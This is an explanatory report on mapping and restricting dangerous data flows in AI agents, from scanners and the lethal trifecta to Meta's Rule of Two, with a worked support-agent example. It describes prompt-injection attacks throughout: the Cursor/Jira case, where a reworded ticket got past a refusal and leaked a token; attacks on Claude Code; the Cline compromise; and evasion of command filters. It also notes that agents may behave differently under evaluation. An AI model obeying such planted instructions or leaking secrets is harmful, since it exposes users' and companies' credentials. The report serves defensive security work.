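Invariant Labs released a preview of toxic flow analysis in a scanner called MCP-scan, which Snyk now calls Agent Scan. According to Snyk, the scanner looks in the usual configuration folders of 13 agent applications, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It finds the MCP servers they use, connects to them and retrieves the tool descriptions. It also finds skills, which are packages of instructions an agent can load for a particular kind of task. According to a copy of Snyk's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, the scanner detects more than 15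 kinds of risk, including toxic flows and instructions hidden in tool descriptions.

The support agent probably runs on a company server rather than a laptop, so the platform team would have to point the scanner at the agent's configuration file. According to another copy of the instructions, MCP Directory's *Snyk Agent Scan*, the scanner shows only the top three tools in a toxic flow by default. The team would need to turn on the option to list them all, or it could mistake a shortened report for a complete map.

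A scan can itself be risky. To get the descriptions from a server on the same machine, Agent Scan has to start the server using the command in the configuration file, so it will run a malicious command if an attacker has put one there. The scanner asks for permission before starting each of these servers, but automated runs need a setting that skips this step. Snyk recommends scanning unfamiliar configurations in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a harmful program can do little damage.

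Agent Scan sends skills, tool names and tool descriptions to Snyk for analysis. Snyk says it does not store the contents or results of tool calls. The compliance officer may still want to approve this, since descriptions of internal tools can reveal how a company's systems work.

The scanner mostly covers the configuration half of the method. In May 2025, MCP-scan also had a proxy mode that examined calls as they passed between an agent and its servers, but the commands Snyk lists for Agent Scan only scan or inspect configurations and skills. A background mode repeats the scan at regular intervals and reports to a central Snyk service. This helps a security team notice new tools but does not show what the agents do with them.

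Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, rates tools and techniques twice a year. Its *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (November 2025) rated the technique "Assess" and described it as promising but "still in its early stages". "Assess" ranks below "Adopt" and "Trial", and means that companies should explore the technique to understand how it would affect them.

Thoughtworks' *Technology Radar* (2026), published in April, kept the same rating but gave much firmer advice. Thoughtworks now called toxic flow analysis a primary technique for examining agents and said it would "strongly encourage" teams to use it. It also rated the scanner "Assess", and Thoughtworks' *Agent Scan* (2026) advises teams to confirm that the scanner is useful in their own environment before they make it a condition of release. The example company could follow this advice by mapping the support agent now without letting the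 scanner block a release.

Agent Scan is not in the November 2026 edition. This does not necessarily mean that Thoughtworks thinks less of it, because the firm routinely makes room for new entries by dropping ones that have not changed category.

### Where maps go wrong

A single wrong label can remove every path from the map. If someone labels the tickets as trusted because the company stores them in its own database, u becomes zero and all eight paths disappear. If the secrets tool has no sensitivity label, paths 2 and 5 are missing. Ntousakis acknowledges in the thesis that people may label tools inconsistently by hand, and that two levels, high and low, are too coarse to distinguish different types of private data. He leaves automatic labelling, based on an agent's code and observed behaviour, to future work.

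A tool may also need different labels for different calls. GitHub's file reader can open public and private repositories, so neither a "high" nor a "low" label is always right. Ntousakis suggests that the tool could return a label with each file, or that its developer could split it into one tool for public files and another for private ones. Splitting it makes the map more accurate, but the agent then has to choose the right tool. If the tool returns the label only with the file, teams drawing the map in advance have to assume the most restrictive label.

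The ticket tool in the example may have a similar problem, because customers sometimes put account details or passwords in their complaints. The tickets would then be sensitive as well as untrusted, and path 7 could send one customer's details to another. The head of customer service should look through some real tickets before deciding on the label.

Tools that both read and send are easy to put in only one group. A web search reads results, but it also sends the search terms to whoever runs the search service. Some sinks are not tools. Snyk counts the model's answer as a sink if the recipient is untrusted. If the company later put the support agent in a chat window on its website, every answer would become a sink, even though the list of tools had not changed.

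Memory can connect sessions that look harmless on their own. Suppose the support agent reads a malicious ticket on Monday and saves a note about it, then loads the note on Tuesday while working with production secrets. A map of Tuesday's session would show no ticket, yet the ticket's text could still influence the agent. Ntousakis's system tracks confidentiality within a session and normally starts each new session at low confidentiality, so Monday's label would not carry over unless the company also labelled the memory. The map should show memory as both a source and a sink, with the labels of everything the agent might have saved there.

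Other agents can cause the same problem. The company might split the work so that one agent reads tickets and another, which has the secrets and the deployment tool, makes the repairs. Neither agent has a complete path by itself, but if the ticket agent can send requests to the repair agent, those requests can include a stranger's instructions. Thoughtworks warned in 2025 that agents can complete the lethal trifecta by calling one another. It also expects safer systems to consist of several agents with narrow powers, which makes mapping the calls between them more important. The simplest method is to treat the agent being called as a tool and give it the labels of everything it can reach. Ntousakis's thesis does not test systems with several agents.

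Some tools never reach the inventory. Snyk's *Evo Agent Scan* says developers often install MCP servers and skills without a security review. It also says 13.4% of agent skills have at least one critical security problem, such as malware or an exposed secret, although Snyk sells a product for finding such problems. Thoughtworks says its teams have seen a related risk, in which an attacker publishes a skill that looks useful but contains hidden instructions to send out sensitive data.

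People who don't write code can now build agents too. Thoughtworks suggests giving them an internal place to experiment, where the company can track use, and a shared catalogue of existing workflows. A ban might encourage them to hide what they build.

A complete list of MCP servers would still leave gaps, because an agent with access to a command line can run other programs on the machine. Thoughtworks advises against using MCP by default and says a well-designed command-line program often gives an agent everything it needs. Command-line programs may be simpler for developers, but they will not appear in an MCP server's list of tools, so the inventory has to cover them separately.

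### How accurate the scanners are

Snyk and Thoughtworks give no measured error rate for Agent Scan. The July 2025 announcements of toxic flow analysis include no figures for missed dangerous paths or false warnings. The GitHub demonstration shows that Invariant Labs' analyser could find one serious path, but that is little evidence of what it would miss elsewhere. Thoughtworks says each team needs to check the rate of false warnings in its own environment.

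False warnings could be a serious problem. According to Thoughtworks, most useful agents now have all three elements of the trifecta by default. A scanner that reported every agent with all three would therefore flag most of them, and developers would soon ignore it. The scanner has to distinguish the paths that matter most, so scoring paths well is as important as finding many of them.

Rubinlake's *Agent Scan Assess* recommends testing the scanner on configurations known to be safe and on deliberately vulnerable ones. Snyk includes a vulnerable demonstration server with the software, but the example company could also use its own map. The security team would scan the support agent's configuration and compare the report with the eight paths. If the scanner found six, it would have missed a quarter of them. The team could then remove the ticket tool, leaving no untrusted source, and scan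 again. Any path from untrusted input that the scanner still reported would be a false warning, or would mean the team had mislabelled another tool.

Eight paths are too few to give a reliable error rate for other agents. The comparison also depends on a map that people drew by hand, and they may have made the same mistakes as the scanner. For example, if the people and the scanner both rely on a tool description that doesn't mention an outside connection, both will miss the path that uses that connection.

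## Turning flow analysis into evidence for a rule

The security team now has a list of eight paths, but the developers can fairly ask why they should give up a tool because of a path on a map. The map does not show whether the support agent would take a path, how often, or what the company would lose. Some rules need that evidence and others do not, so the team has to know what each kind of evidence can justify.

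### Four grades of evidence

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open | Rule it can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| The path exists in the configuration | The agent's tools and credentials allow the flow | Whether an agent would ever take it | A ban, if the loss would be severe and there is another way to do the work; otherwise a hold until someone tests the path |
| A test drove an agent along it | This agent, with this model and these settings, can take the path | How often it would happen in real use, and whether other agents would do the same | A ban, or a condition that stops the same test from succeeding |
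| Production logs show it happening | The flow has occurred in the company's own work | Whether the cause was an attack or an accident, and how many cases the logs missed | An immediate stop, then a lasting rule that fits the cause |
| Another organisation suffered loss by it | The harm is real, and someone has paid for it | Whether the company has the same path | An urgent check of every agent, and a temporary block on any that has the path |

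A company does not have to collect these in order. If the security team waited for a production log of path 2 (tickets → secrets → reply), it would act only after a stranger had received a live key.

The configuration can show that a path exists, but a scan that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that no path exists. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested two scanners on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The first, which reads source code, flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because it could not parse JavaScript properly. The second, which monitored the servers as they ran, flagged all nine.

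A test result applies only to the agent the team tested. In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) used attacks hidden in tool descriptions to compare seven applications that connect models to tools. Claude Desktop had strong protections, while the code editor Cursor was highly susceptible. The example company therefore can't rely on another team's test of a different application. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, so test tickets should look like real ones. A path stays on the map even after a clean test. Zhou and Zhang argue that an evaluation should cover both what an agent did and the unauthorised effects it could still produce.

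Logs can provide strong evidence of a leak but only weak evidence that none occurred. According to the agencies, agent logs are often long and repetitive, and tools may act outside the area that the company monitors. Reading the agent's answers is not enough either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which most attacks counted only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of them. Contestants still produced 8,648 successful attacks. The company should therefore log each tool call and its arguments.

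Before using a loss at another organisation as evidence for a rule, the team has to check that its cause matches the flow the rule would forbid. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mentions a flaw in the MCP server of Asana, a maker of project-management software, that exposed project data from about 1,000 organisations. The server had failed to keep customers' data separate. That is a good reason to check how a server separates customers' data, but it is weak evidence about whether an agent would send a key to a ticket's author. The Pacman attack on GitHub matches the support agent's path 1 much better, but it was only a demonstration.

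### Dangerous combinations on public servers

Two research groups have searched public MCP servers for tools that are dangerous together. For *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. Their software finds the code behind each tool and uses a language model to identify what the tool reads and changes. It then checks every ordered pair of tools on a server to see whether the first could feed or enable the second. Fixed rules keep only chains of at most four tools that start with untrusted input and end in a dangerous action.

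The software produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, of which 8,422 (31%) involved a chain of tools. In one case, a tool that runs commands blocks dangerous ones but checks only the text of the command. An attacker can use another tool on the same server to write the forbidden command to a file, then run that file with the first tool.

Zha and colleagues separate candidates, reports and confirmed findings. A candidate has passed the fixed rules. A report adds a proposed attack and the effect it should have, and a finding is confirmed only when a person reproduces that effect in a sandbox. They checked all 150 reports from a random sample of 100 servers and confirmed 124, including 19 of the 20 chains. When they tried the last tool in each of those 19 chains by itself, the harmful effect never appeared, so a reviewer looking only at that tool would probably have approved it.

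However, the analysts called the tools themselves. This proved that the tools can do the damage, but not that an attacker could get a model to use them that way. Their confirmed findings are therefore stronger evidence than a path found in a configuration, but weaker evidence than a test of an agent.

Zha and colleagues also point out that the 8,422 reports are not a count of vulnerable systems. The 19 confirmed chains came from just nine servers. Servers with 50 or more tools produced almost a third of all chain reports, but none of the 20 reports that the analysts checked came from those servers. The software can also miss chains. When the researchers switched off some of its filters, they confirmed 44 more findings in the same sample but also got many more false reports. The software also does not detect chains that cross from one server to another, which an agent like the support agent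 may well have.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, searched 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers for the parts of such cross-server chains, using abilities that match the three parts of the lethal trifecta. Based on the tools' descriptions, a language model and three human reviewers flagged 5,666 tools. The researchers then had an AI application call the flagged tools and confirmed that 1,062 (8.7% of all those examined) had at least one of the abilities in practice. The others were not all false alarms, because many servers needed accounts or other systems that the researchers could not set up.

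Those 1,062 tools were spread over 370 servers, only two of which had all three abilities. A company that approved servers one at a time would almost never see a complete chain, even if its agents combined several servers.

### What a clean test proves

To test path 2, the security team could copy the support agent into a sandbox, put a fake key in its secrets store and send it attack tickets. Li and colleagues used this method to measure how often agents accidentally leak credentials, planting realistic fake ones and searching for them in the agents' later tool calls. A search for the exact text misses a key that the agent has encoded or described, so the team should also look for altered versions. It should also record every run in which the agent read the key without sending it, because the attack completed the first of its two steps.

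Suppose the agent leaks nothing in 300 runs. If the true chance of a leak is p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The team wants the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result. By convention, this is the value at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 runs, the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. With 30 runs the limit would be 10%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 runs.

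The clean test cannot rule out a success rate of 1%, which may still be too high. If each malicious ticket had a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sent 100 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

The runs must also be independent, so repeating one ticket 300 times does not test 300 attacks. If the team writes 30 tickets and runs each ten times, it learns a good deal about those 30 tickets, but it has a sample of only 30 from all the tickets someone might write in the same style. The upper limit on the share of such tickets that would work is then closer to 10%. The team should clear the agent's memory between runs so that one ticket cannot affect the next.

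Small samples can make a path look safer than it is. In one of Li and colleagues' nine groups of tasks, the agent came across secrets while doing something else. GPT-5.4 leaked none in 39 runs of these tasks, but their 95% interval for the leak rate still reaches 9%.

The most important limit of the rule of three is that it applies only to attacks like those in the test, and an attacker will look for a different kind.

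### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test uses attacks written in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The attacks came from automated search, models trained to attack, and a contest with more than 500 people. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of attacks succeeded. Two of the defences rely on the wording of the prompt. One marks the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks had succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search raised that to over 95%.

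Models have become harder to fool since then, but *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers have improved too. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, built 100 scenarios in which an agent reads a tool result containing an injected instruction to do something harmless but unrelated to the user's task. In one scenario, the instruction tells an agent booking a tutoring session to record somebody's blood pressure. Sixteen attacking agents work on each scenario in teams of two, sharing notes and copying each other's best attempts, with up to 320 tries between them.

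Three weaker models each failed to attack Gemini 4 Argon successfully in any of 100 scenarios within 150 tries. By the rule of three, each result would put the share of vulnerable scenarios below about 3%. Kurakin and colleagues then used Gemini 4 Argon itself as the attacker, and it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 with the full 320. The 3% bound was sound for the weaker attackers but far too low for the stronger one. They had turned off the protections that Google runs outside the model, so a complete product might do better.

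Adaptation does not always make such a large difference. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences for a small model, Qwen3-4B. Averaged across the defences, the best attack's success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Some of the defences that looked strongest against fixed attacks failed up to half the time against adaptive ones.

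*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an attacking agent that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three would put the upper limit on its leak rate at 0.02%, but that rule assumes independent attempts, and this attacker learned from each one. The better reason to trust the filter is that an attacker cannot persuade ordinary code to ignore its instructions. The team would still have to check which forms of a secret the filter recognises.

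The example company should therefore report two results for each path, one from the fixed tickets and one from an adaptive tester with a stated limit on time or attempts. The fixed tickets are easy to rerun whenever the agent changes, and they show whether an old weakness has returned. The adaptive tester's result shows how much effort a new attack takes.

### When a possible path is a likely one

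The developers' main objection is that a possible path is not necessarily a likely one, and they have evidence for it. Zhao and colleagues built ten complete chains from popular tools and ran each ten times in Cursor, with automatic execution turned on. Nine chains leaked private data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 runs did. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming music collections, and the researchers found it hard to get the model to connect them. They then tested the chain that had worked most often on seven models in five applications. For GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the attack failed in all 75 attempts on each model.

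Security teams reply that an attacker chooses the path. If another chain works eight times out of ten, the attacker can use it instead of going through the music collection. An average over all the paths is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

The attacker can also choose how often to try. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so the researchers treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But even at 0.5%, someone who made 300 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. In the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

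The developers are right when the danger is an accident, because nobody is steering the agent towards the worst path. Li and colleagues found that accidental leaks depended heavily on the kind of task. GPT-5.4 copied credentials across a boundary in 74.4% of runs when it moved material from a browser into local files or databases, and in 2.6% when it wrote documents from files. A team that banned both flows because both are possible would, in the second case, give up a lot of useful work to prevent a few leaks. The developers are also right if the path fails when someone tries it, for example because the secrets tool returns only test keys.

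Security is right when outsiders can write to the source, can try repeatedly with little effort, and could cause a loss that the company cannot undo. Path 2 meets all three conditions, since anyone can open a ticket and the company can't take back a key once a stranger has it. Path 7, in which the agent makes a false promise, is just as open to outsiders. But the company can correct most false promises, so it could reasonably measure how often they happen before deciding on a rule.

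### Severity scores built on guesses

A severity score may not settle such arguments, because it depends on a guess about likelihood. Many companies calculate the score by multiplying a likelihood from 1 to 5 by a loss from 1 to 5. Suppose the security team gives path 2 a loss of 5, but the people in the room guess likelihoods from 1 to 4. Its score could be anywhere from 5 to 20. If path 7 has a loss of 2 and a likelihood of 4, it scores 8. Path 2 could therefore rank below path 7 or far above it, depending on whose guess is used.

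Weights can hide the same problem. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) scores the security of MCP servers by giving each high-severity finding 5 points, each medium one 3 and each low one 1. These weights are a judgement about what matters. If a company added up points like these, five minor lapses would count as much as one direct way to take over a server.

Huang and colleagues use words instead of numbers and rate Langflow, a tool for building agents visually, as "Low to High". This range accurately reflects how much depends on how people set it up, but nobody could use it to rank Langflow against the other applications.

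Scores are still useful for deciding which paths to examine first. When the team decides on a rule, it should look at each input separately, along with who supplied it and, if it is a guess, a range. The team needs a more exact figure only if the decision would change within that range, in which case it should test that input next.

### An evidence record for path 2

The company can put all of this on one page so that anyone who later questions the rule can see the evidence for it. The figures in this record are invented.

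| Entry | Public ticket → production secret → public reply |
|---|---|
| Path | Read tickets → Read secrets → Reply to ticket. The platform team found it in the configuration and confirmed that the credential opens live keys. |
| Labels and who set them | Tickets: untrusted input (head of customer service). Secrets: production secrets (manager of the platform team). Reply: external sink (platform team). |
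| Fixed test | 30 attack tickets, ten runs each, with a fake key in a sandbox. No leaks in 300 runs. |
| Adaptive test | One tester, two days, 200 tickets. Three leaks. |
| Production logs | None, because the agent has not launched. |
| Loss elsewhere | Not used in this decision. |
| Possible loss | A stranger could read every customer's records until the platform team replaced the key. Replacement takes about four hours, but the team might not notice the leak for weeks. |
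| Work a ban would stop | Reproducing faults on the live system. The developers estimate that one repair in eight needs this; nobody has measured it. |
| Alternatives | A key to a test system with invented customers; a separate program that runs a fixed check with the live key and tells the agent only "pass" or "fail"; an engineer who reproduces the fault. |
| Decision | Forbid the flow for every agent. Remove the secrets tool from the support agent and build the pass-or-fail program. Security team, 4 December 2026. |
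| Review date | 4 March 2027, or earlier if the company changes the model, a tool or a credential. |

The three leaks make the record more persuasive, but the decision does not depend on them. If the tester had found no leaks, a leaked key would still expose every customer, and the agent could still get most of what it needs from the pass-or-fail program. The developers' estimate is the weakest entry. If the true figure were one repair in two, the company would have to put more work into the alternatives, but it would still have no good reason to let a key reach a stranger.

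Test results would matter more for a path with a smaller loss. If path 7 produced three false promises in 200 attempts, the team might let the agent reply but have a person check any message that offers money. The team would then need to test the agent with that check in place and add the results to the record.

The review date matters because the evidence goes out of date. Huang and colleagues describe attacks in which a tool behaves well until a company approves it, then becomes malicious. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend continuing to evaluate agents as their models, tools and access change. In March, the tester should rerun the three tickets that worked and then spend another two days looking for new ones, because other tickets may work on a newer model even if the old ones fail.

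## Choosing the flows to forbid

The security team has forbidden path 2, which could take a production secret from the support agent's secrets tool to a stranger. It still has to decide on the other paths, and it can't spend two days testing every path of every agent. The team can use two rules of thumb, Simon Willison's lethal trifecta and Meta's Agents Rule of Two, to pick out the combinations of tools that need attention first. Both are too coarse to decide every case, so the team also needs a reason for choosing a ban over an approval step.

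### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", advises people who combine tools to avoid having private data, untrusted content and external communication all at once. His reason is that nobody knows how to reliably stop a model from following planted instructions. Some vendors sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks, but Willison calls that a failing grade in web security, because attackers look for the attacks that still work.

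Teams still have to choose which part of the trifecta to remove. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2026), a collection on his website, Willison recommends restricting the agent's ability to send data out, which usually reduces its usefulness the least. OpenAI does this in Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting released in June 2026. The setting uses fixed rules to limit network requests that could carry data to an attacker, but planted text can still reach the model and distort its answers.

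However, teams can easily miss a route by which data can leave. Anthropic had limited which addresses Claude's web tool could open, so that an attacker could not make it send private data in a new address. But the tool could still follow links on pages it had already opened. A researcher, Ayush Paul, built a site where Claude spelled out its user's name, home city and employer by choosing which links to follow. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

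### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, also covers agents that change things. The name comes from a rule for programmers on Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, code may combine no more than two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

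- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

A new session begins when the agent starts again with an empty context. If a task needs all three properties in the same session, Meta says the agent needs supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or through "another reliable means of validation".

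Meta illustrates the rule with an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email could contain instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The developers can prevent this by letting the assistant read email only from trusted senders, by giving it no real private data, or by having a person check each draft addressed to an untrusted recipient. Each of Meta's three other hypothetical agents gives up or restricts a different property.

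| Agent | Properties it keeps | How the developers restrict the remaining property |
|---|---|---|
| Public travel assistant | Reads the web; has the user's private details | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent opens only addresses that trusted sources supplied |
| Web research assistant | Reads the web; sends requests to any site | The browser runs in a sandbox without saved logins, and the agent gets little private information beyond the user's request |
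| Internal coding agent | Reaches production systems; can change them | A filter removes data by untrusted authors, and people review anything it removed by mistake |

An agent can also change its combination partway through a session. For example, it could research a problem on the web, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens an internal system. Text planted by an attacker may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send anything out. Meta calls this a one-way switch, because restoring communication afterwards would give the attacker a way to extract data from the internal system.

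Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary security practice, such as giving each program only the access it needs. The rule does not prevent an agent's own mistakes, excessive permissions or misleading answers, and a user may approve a harmful action without reading it. Meta also expects some useful agents not to fit the rule, such as a background process that nobody is available to supervise.

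### Objections to the Rule of Two

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule as the best practical advice available while defences against prompt injection remain unreliable. But he soon objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as "safe". An agent with that combination can do harm without accessing private data, as on path 8 (tickets → deploy).

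One of the rule's authors replied that the second property covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without that property may change things only where the result doesn't matter much, such as in a sandbox. Meta also changed "safe" to "lower risk". On this reading, the deployment tool gives the support agent two properties, because production is a sensitive system and deploying changes it. Path 8 therefore has all three. The reply answers Willison's objection, but whether an agent has the second property now depends heavily on what a company calls sensitive.

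The security researcher Michael Bargury raised other problems in an annotated copy of *Agents Rule of Two*. He asked how an agent is supposed to separate the spam in an inbox from the private messages. When one tool supplies both untrusted input and private data, as the example company's ticket tool may, developers can only restrict what the agent sends or changes. Bargury also asked whether changing state includes changes to an agent's own saved notes. He doubted that a coding agent could filter its data by author, because most code changes have no signature to prove who made them.

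The rule can also fail when agents work in a team. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built an accounts-payable team in which each agent individually followed the Rule of Two. One agent read suppliers' emails and passed the invoices to another, which compared them with private records. A coordinator could see the bank's status and change the accounts it held for suppliers, but could not read email. Because the agents passed text to one another, a stranger's instructions in an email could still reach the coordinator.

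Alhindi's test for a team starts with two sets. Let R(U) be the agents that untrusted text can reach, directly or through other agents, and R(P) the agents that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if there is an agent a such that

a ∈ R(U) ∩ R(P), and a can change state or send something out.

To test this, Alhindi sent the team an email containing a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in seven of those the coordinator changed the account. No money went to the attacker, because the agents had approved each invoice with the old account before the change. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with an ordinary program that returned only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the note reached no agent.

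The test used one team, one email and one small model, GPT-4o mini, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. But the email came from the supplier's usual address, as if an attacker had taken over the mailbox. A filter that admitted only trusted senders, as in Meta's inbox example, would probably have let it through.

### Whether better models make the rules unnecessary

Anthropic has the strongest recent evidence that models can resist these attacks. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for most individual and team plans. In this mode, software scans tool results for planted instructions and a classifier checks the agent's actions before they run. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 attack scenarios run ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against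 any of three Claude models. An Anthropic employee wrote that the company should have titled the article "defeating the lethal trifecta".

With no successes in 72 scenarios, the rule of three puts the share of similar scenarios that would succeed below about 4%. However, Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models in the test. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and said the progress of frontier models had made him keener to run agents without access to harmful tools or data. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* later reported that Johann Rehberger, who has spent years testing agents, had attacked Claude Opus 5 in auto mode through a web page it was asked to summarise. The agent ran the attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts. Anthropic told Rehberger that this behaviour was as designed.

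Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Although it is confident in its models, it designed the classifier never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination, the flow that worries the example company most.

### Keeping untrusted input away from production secrets

The ban on path 2 covers only one way a key can leak. Path 5 puts the key in code that customers can download, and a new tool could open another route. The security team can cover all of these with a broader rule that no agent may have untrusted input and a production secret in the same session. The source is any text an outsider could have written, the sink is anything the agent can send or change, and the damage is that an outsider gains access to the live systems.

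This rule blocks the agent's access to the secret, whereas Willison usually prefers to block its means of sending data out. He may be right for most private data, because an agent that can't see a customer's account can't answer questions about it. But an agent rarely needs to see a key, because another program can use the key for it.

The rule must apply to every agent because support tickets can reach agents outside the support desk. Many companies automatically copy customers' messages from a support system such as Zendesk into Jira, where developers track their work. *AgentFlayer*, from Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security for agents, describes what happened when the coding agent Cursor read such a ticket. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) dates the findings to 1 August 2025 and credits Marina Simakov.

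Simakov ran Cursor in a mode that does not ask for approval. When a ticket asked for API keys, Cursor refused and cited good security practice. Given a reworded ticket that avoided the term, Cursor found a login token in the code repository and sent it out. It could send the token through a web request or a comment on the ticket. If Zendesk and the ticket system copied messages in both directions, the comment could go straight back to the attacker in Zendesk.

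In another test, Cursor found dummy cloud credentials elsewhere on the computer, even though Simakov had turned on a setting meant to protect such files. This time Simakov had left approvals on, so Cursor needed permission before it could send them. When Zenity Labs reported the problem, Cursor's team called it a known issue and advised users to connect only to servers with trusted content. Both tests were demonstrations on Simakov's own set-up.

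Other researchers have found a similar path. Willison's *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research* discusses an attack on Atlassian's MCP server in which the data left through the attacker's own support ticket. In June 2026, the security company Tenet used false error reports to reach coding agents. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, assistants at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's harmless test code. Sentry, the error-tracking service involved, blocked the specific text Tenet used, but Tenet thinks a broader fix will be difficult because the agents treat untrusted tool output as instructions.

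An intrusion at Cline, which makes a coding agent, shows that a secret can be at risk even when the agent cannot read it. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes an agent that sorted issues filed on the company's public code repository. The agent could run commands and had no publishing credentials, but it shared a cache, a store of temporary files, with the program that published Cline's nightly releases. A planted instruction could make the agent put altered files in the cache, and the publishing program would then run them with access to its secrets.

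The researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing until Khan went public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong publishing token, leaving the exposed one active. Eight days later, someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which was available for about eight hours. The altered version did little damage because it only installed another, harmless program on users' computers, but an intruder with the same token could have installed any program.

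The example company therefore has to check which secrets its agents can read and also control what the agents pass to programs that hold secrets. The deployment system is one such program, because any code it puts into production runs alongside the live keys.

### Four ways to keep the ban

The simplest way to block a flow of secrets is to remove the secrets tool. Alhindi tested the effect of removing unneeded tools on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attacks in the data an agent reads. When the agent could use every tool, 48% of attacks succeeded. When it could use only the tools each task needed, 7% did. With no attack, the restriction reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 68% to 58%, though the difference was not statistically significant. These results are a best case, because Alhindi took the list of necessary tools from the benchmark's own solutions, and a developer would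 have to guess it in advance.

Every attack that still worked used functions the task needed, such as a payment tool that sent money to the attacker instead of paying a bill. So removing a tool protects only what that tool could reach. The Zenity case shows that the company also has to remove keys from code repositories and any computer where an agent can open files. If an agent must have a key, Willison recommends one for a non-production account with a strict spending limit.

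The company could instead split the work between two agents, so that one reads the tickets and the other has the secrets. This helps only if the first agent cannot pass on a stranger's instructions, and in Alhindi's original team it often passed them on. Several designs therefore restrict what the first agent can send. In *Twin Agent* (2026), an exploring agent sends only bounded hints to the agent that takes privileged actions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes a privileged worker that receives only labelled summaries or extracted fields. A free-text summary could still carry an instruction, so fields with a fixed list of values are safer.

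*L3M* (2026) has the strictest version. A program gives a bug report to a fresh agent with no files and no network access, and asks whether the report describes a particular kind of fault. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats any other reply as "unclear". A choice among three words can convey at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, far too little for an instruction. The agent can still answer wrongly, with or without an attack. The more serious problem for the support agent is lost detail, because a customer's description of a fault may not fit any list of answers.

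The company could keep one agent by having it read the ticket in one session, then start a fresh session with the secrets tool and without the ticket. But the agent would still need to know what to repair, and if it writes itself a note, the note can carry the stranger's instruction across, just as a message between two agents would. The company would have to use fixed fields here too, clear the agent's memory, and keep the tool unavailable during the first session. Meta's one-way switch would not satisfy the ban, because the ticket would remain in the context when the agent read the secret.

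The system that does the work can fetch the secret so that the agent never sees it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes workflows in which agents maintain code repositories with "zero access to secrets". The agent runs in an isolated container and sends its language model requests to a separate program that holds the model's token. Another program, the gateway, holds the credentials for the MCP servers. An attacker who controls the agent therefore finds no token to steal. But GitHub also had to hide selected files on the host machine while leaving the agent the compilers and scripts it needed.

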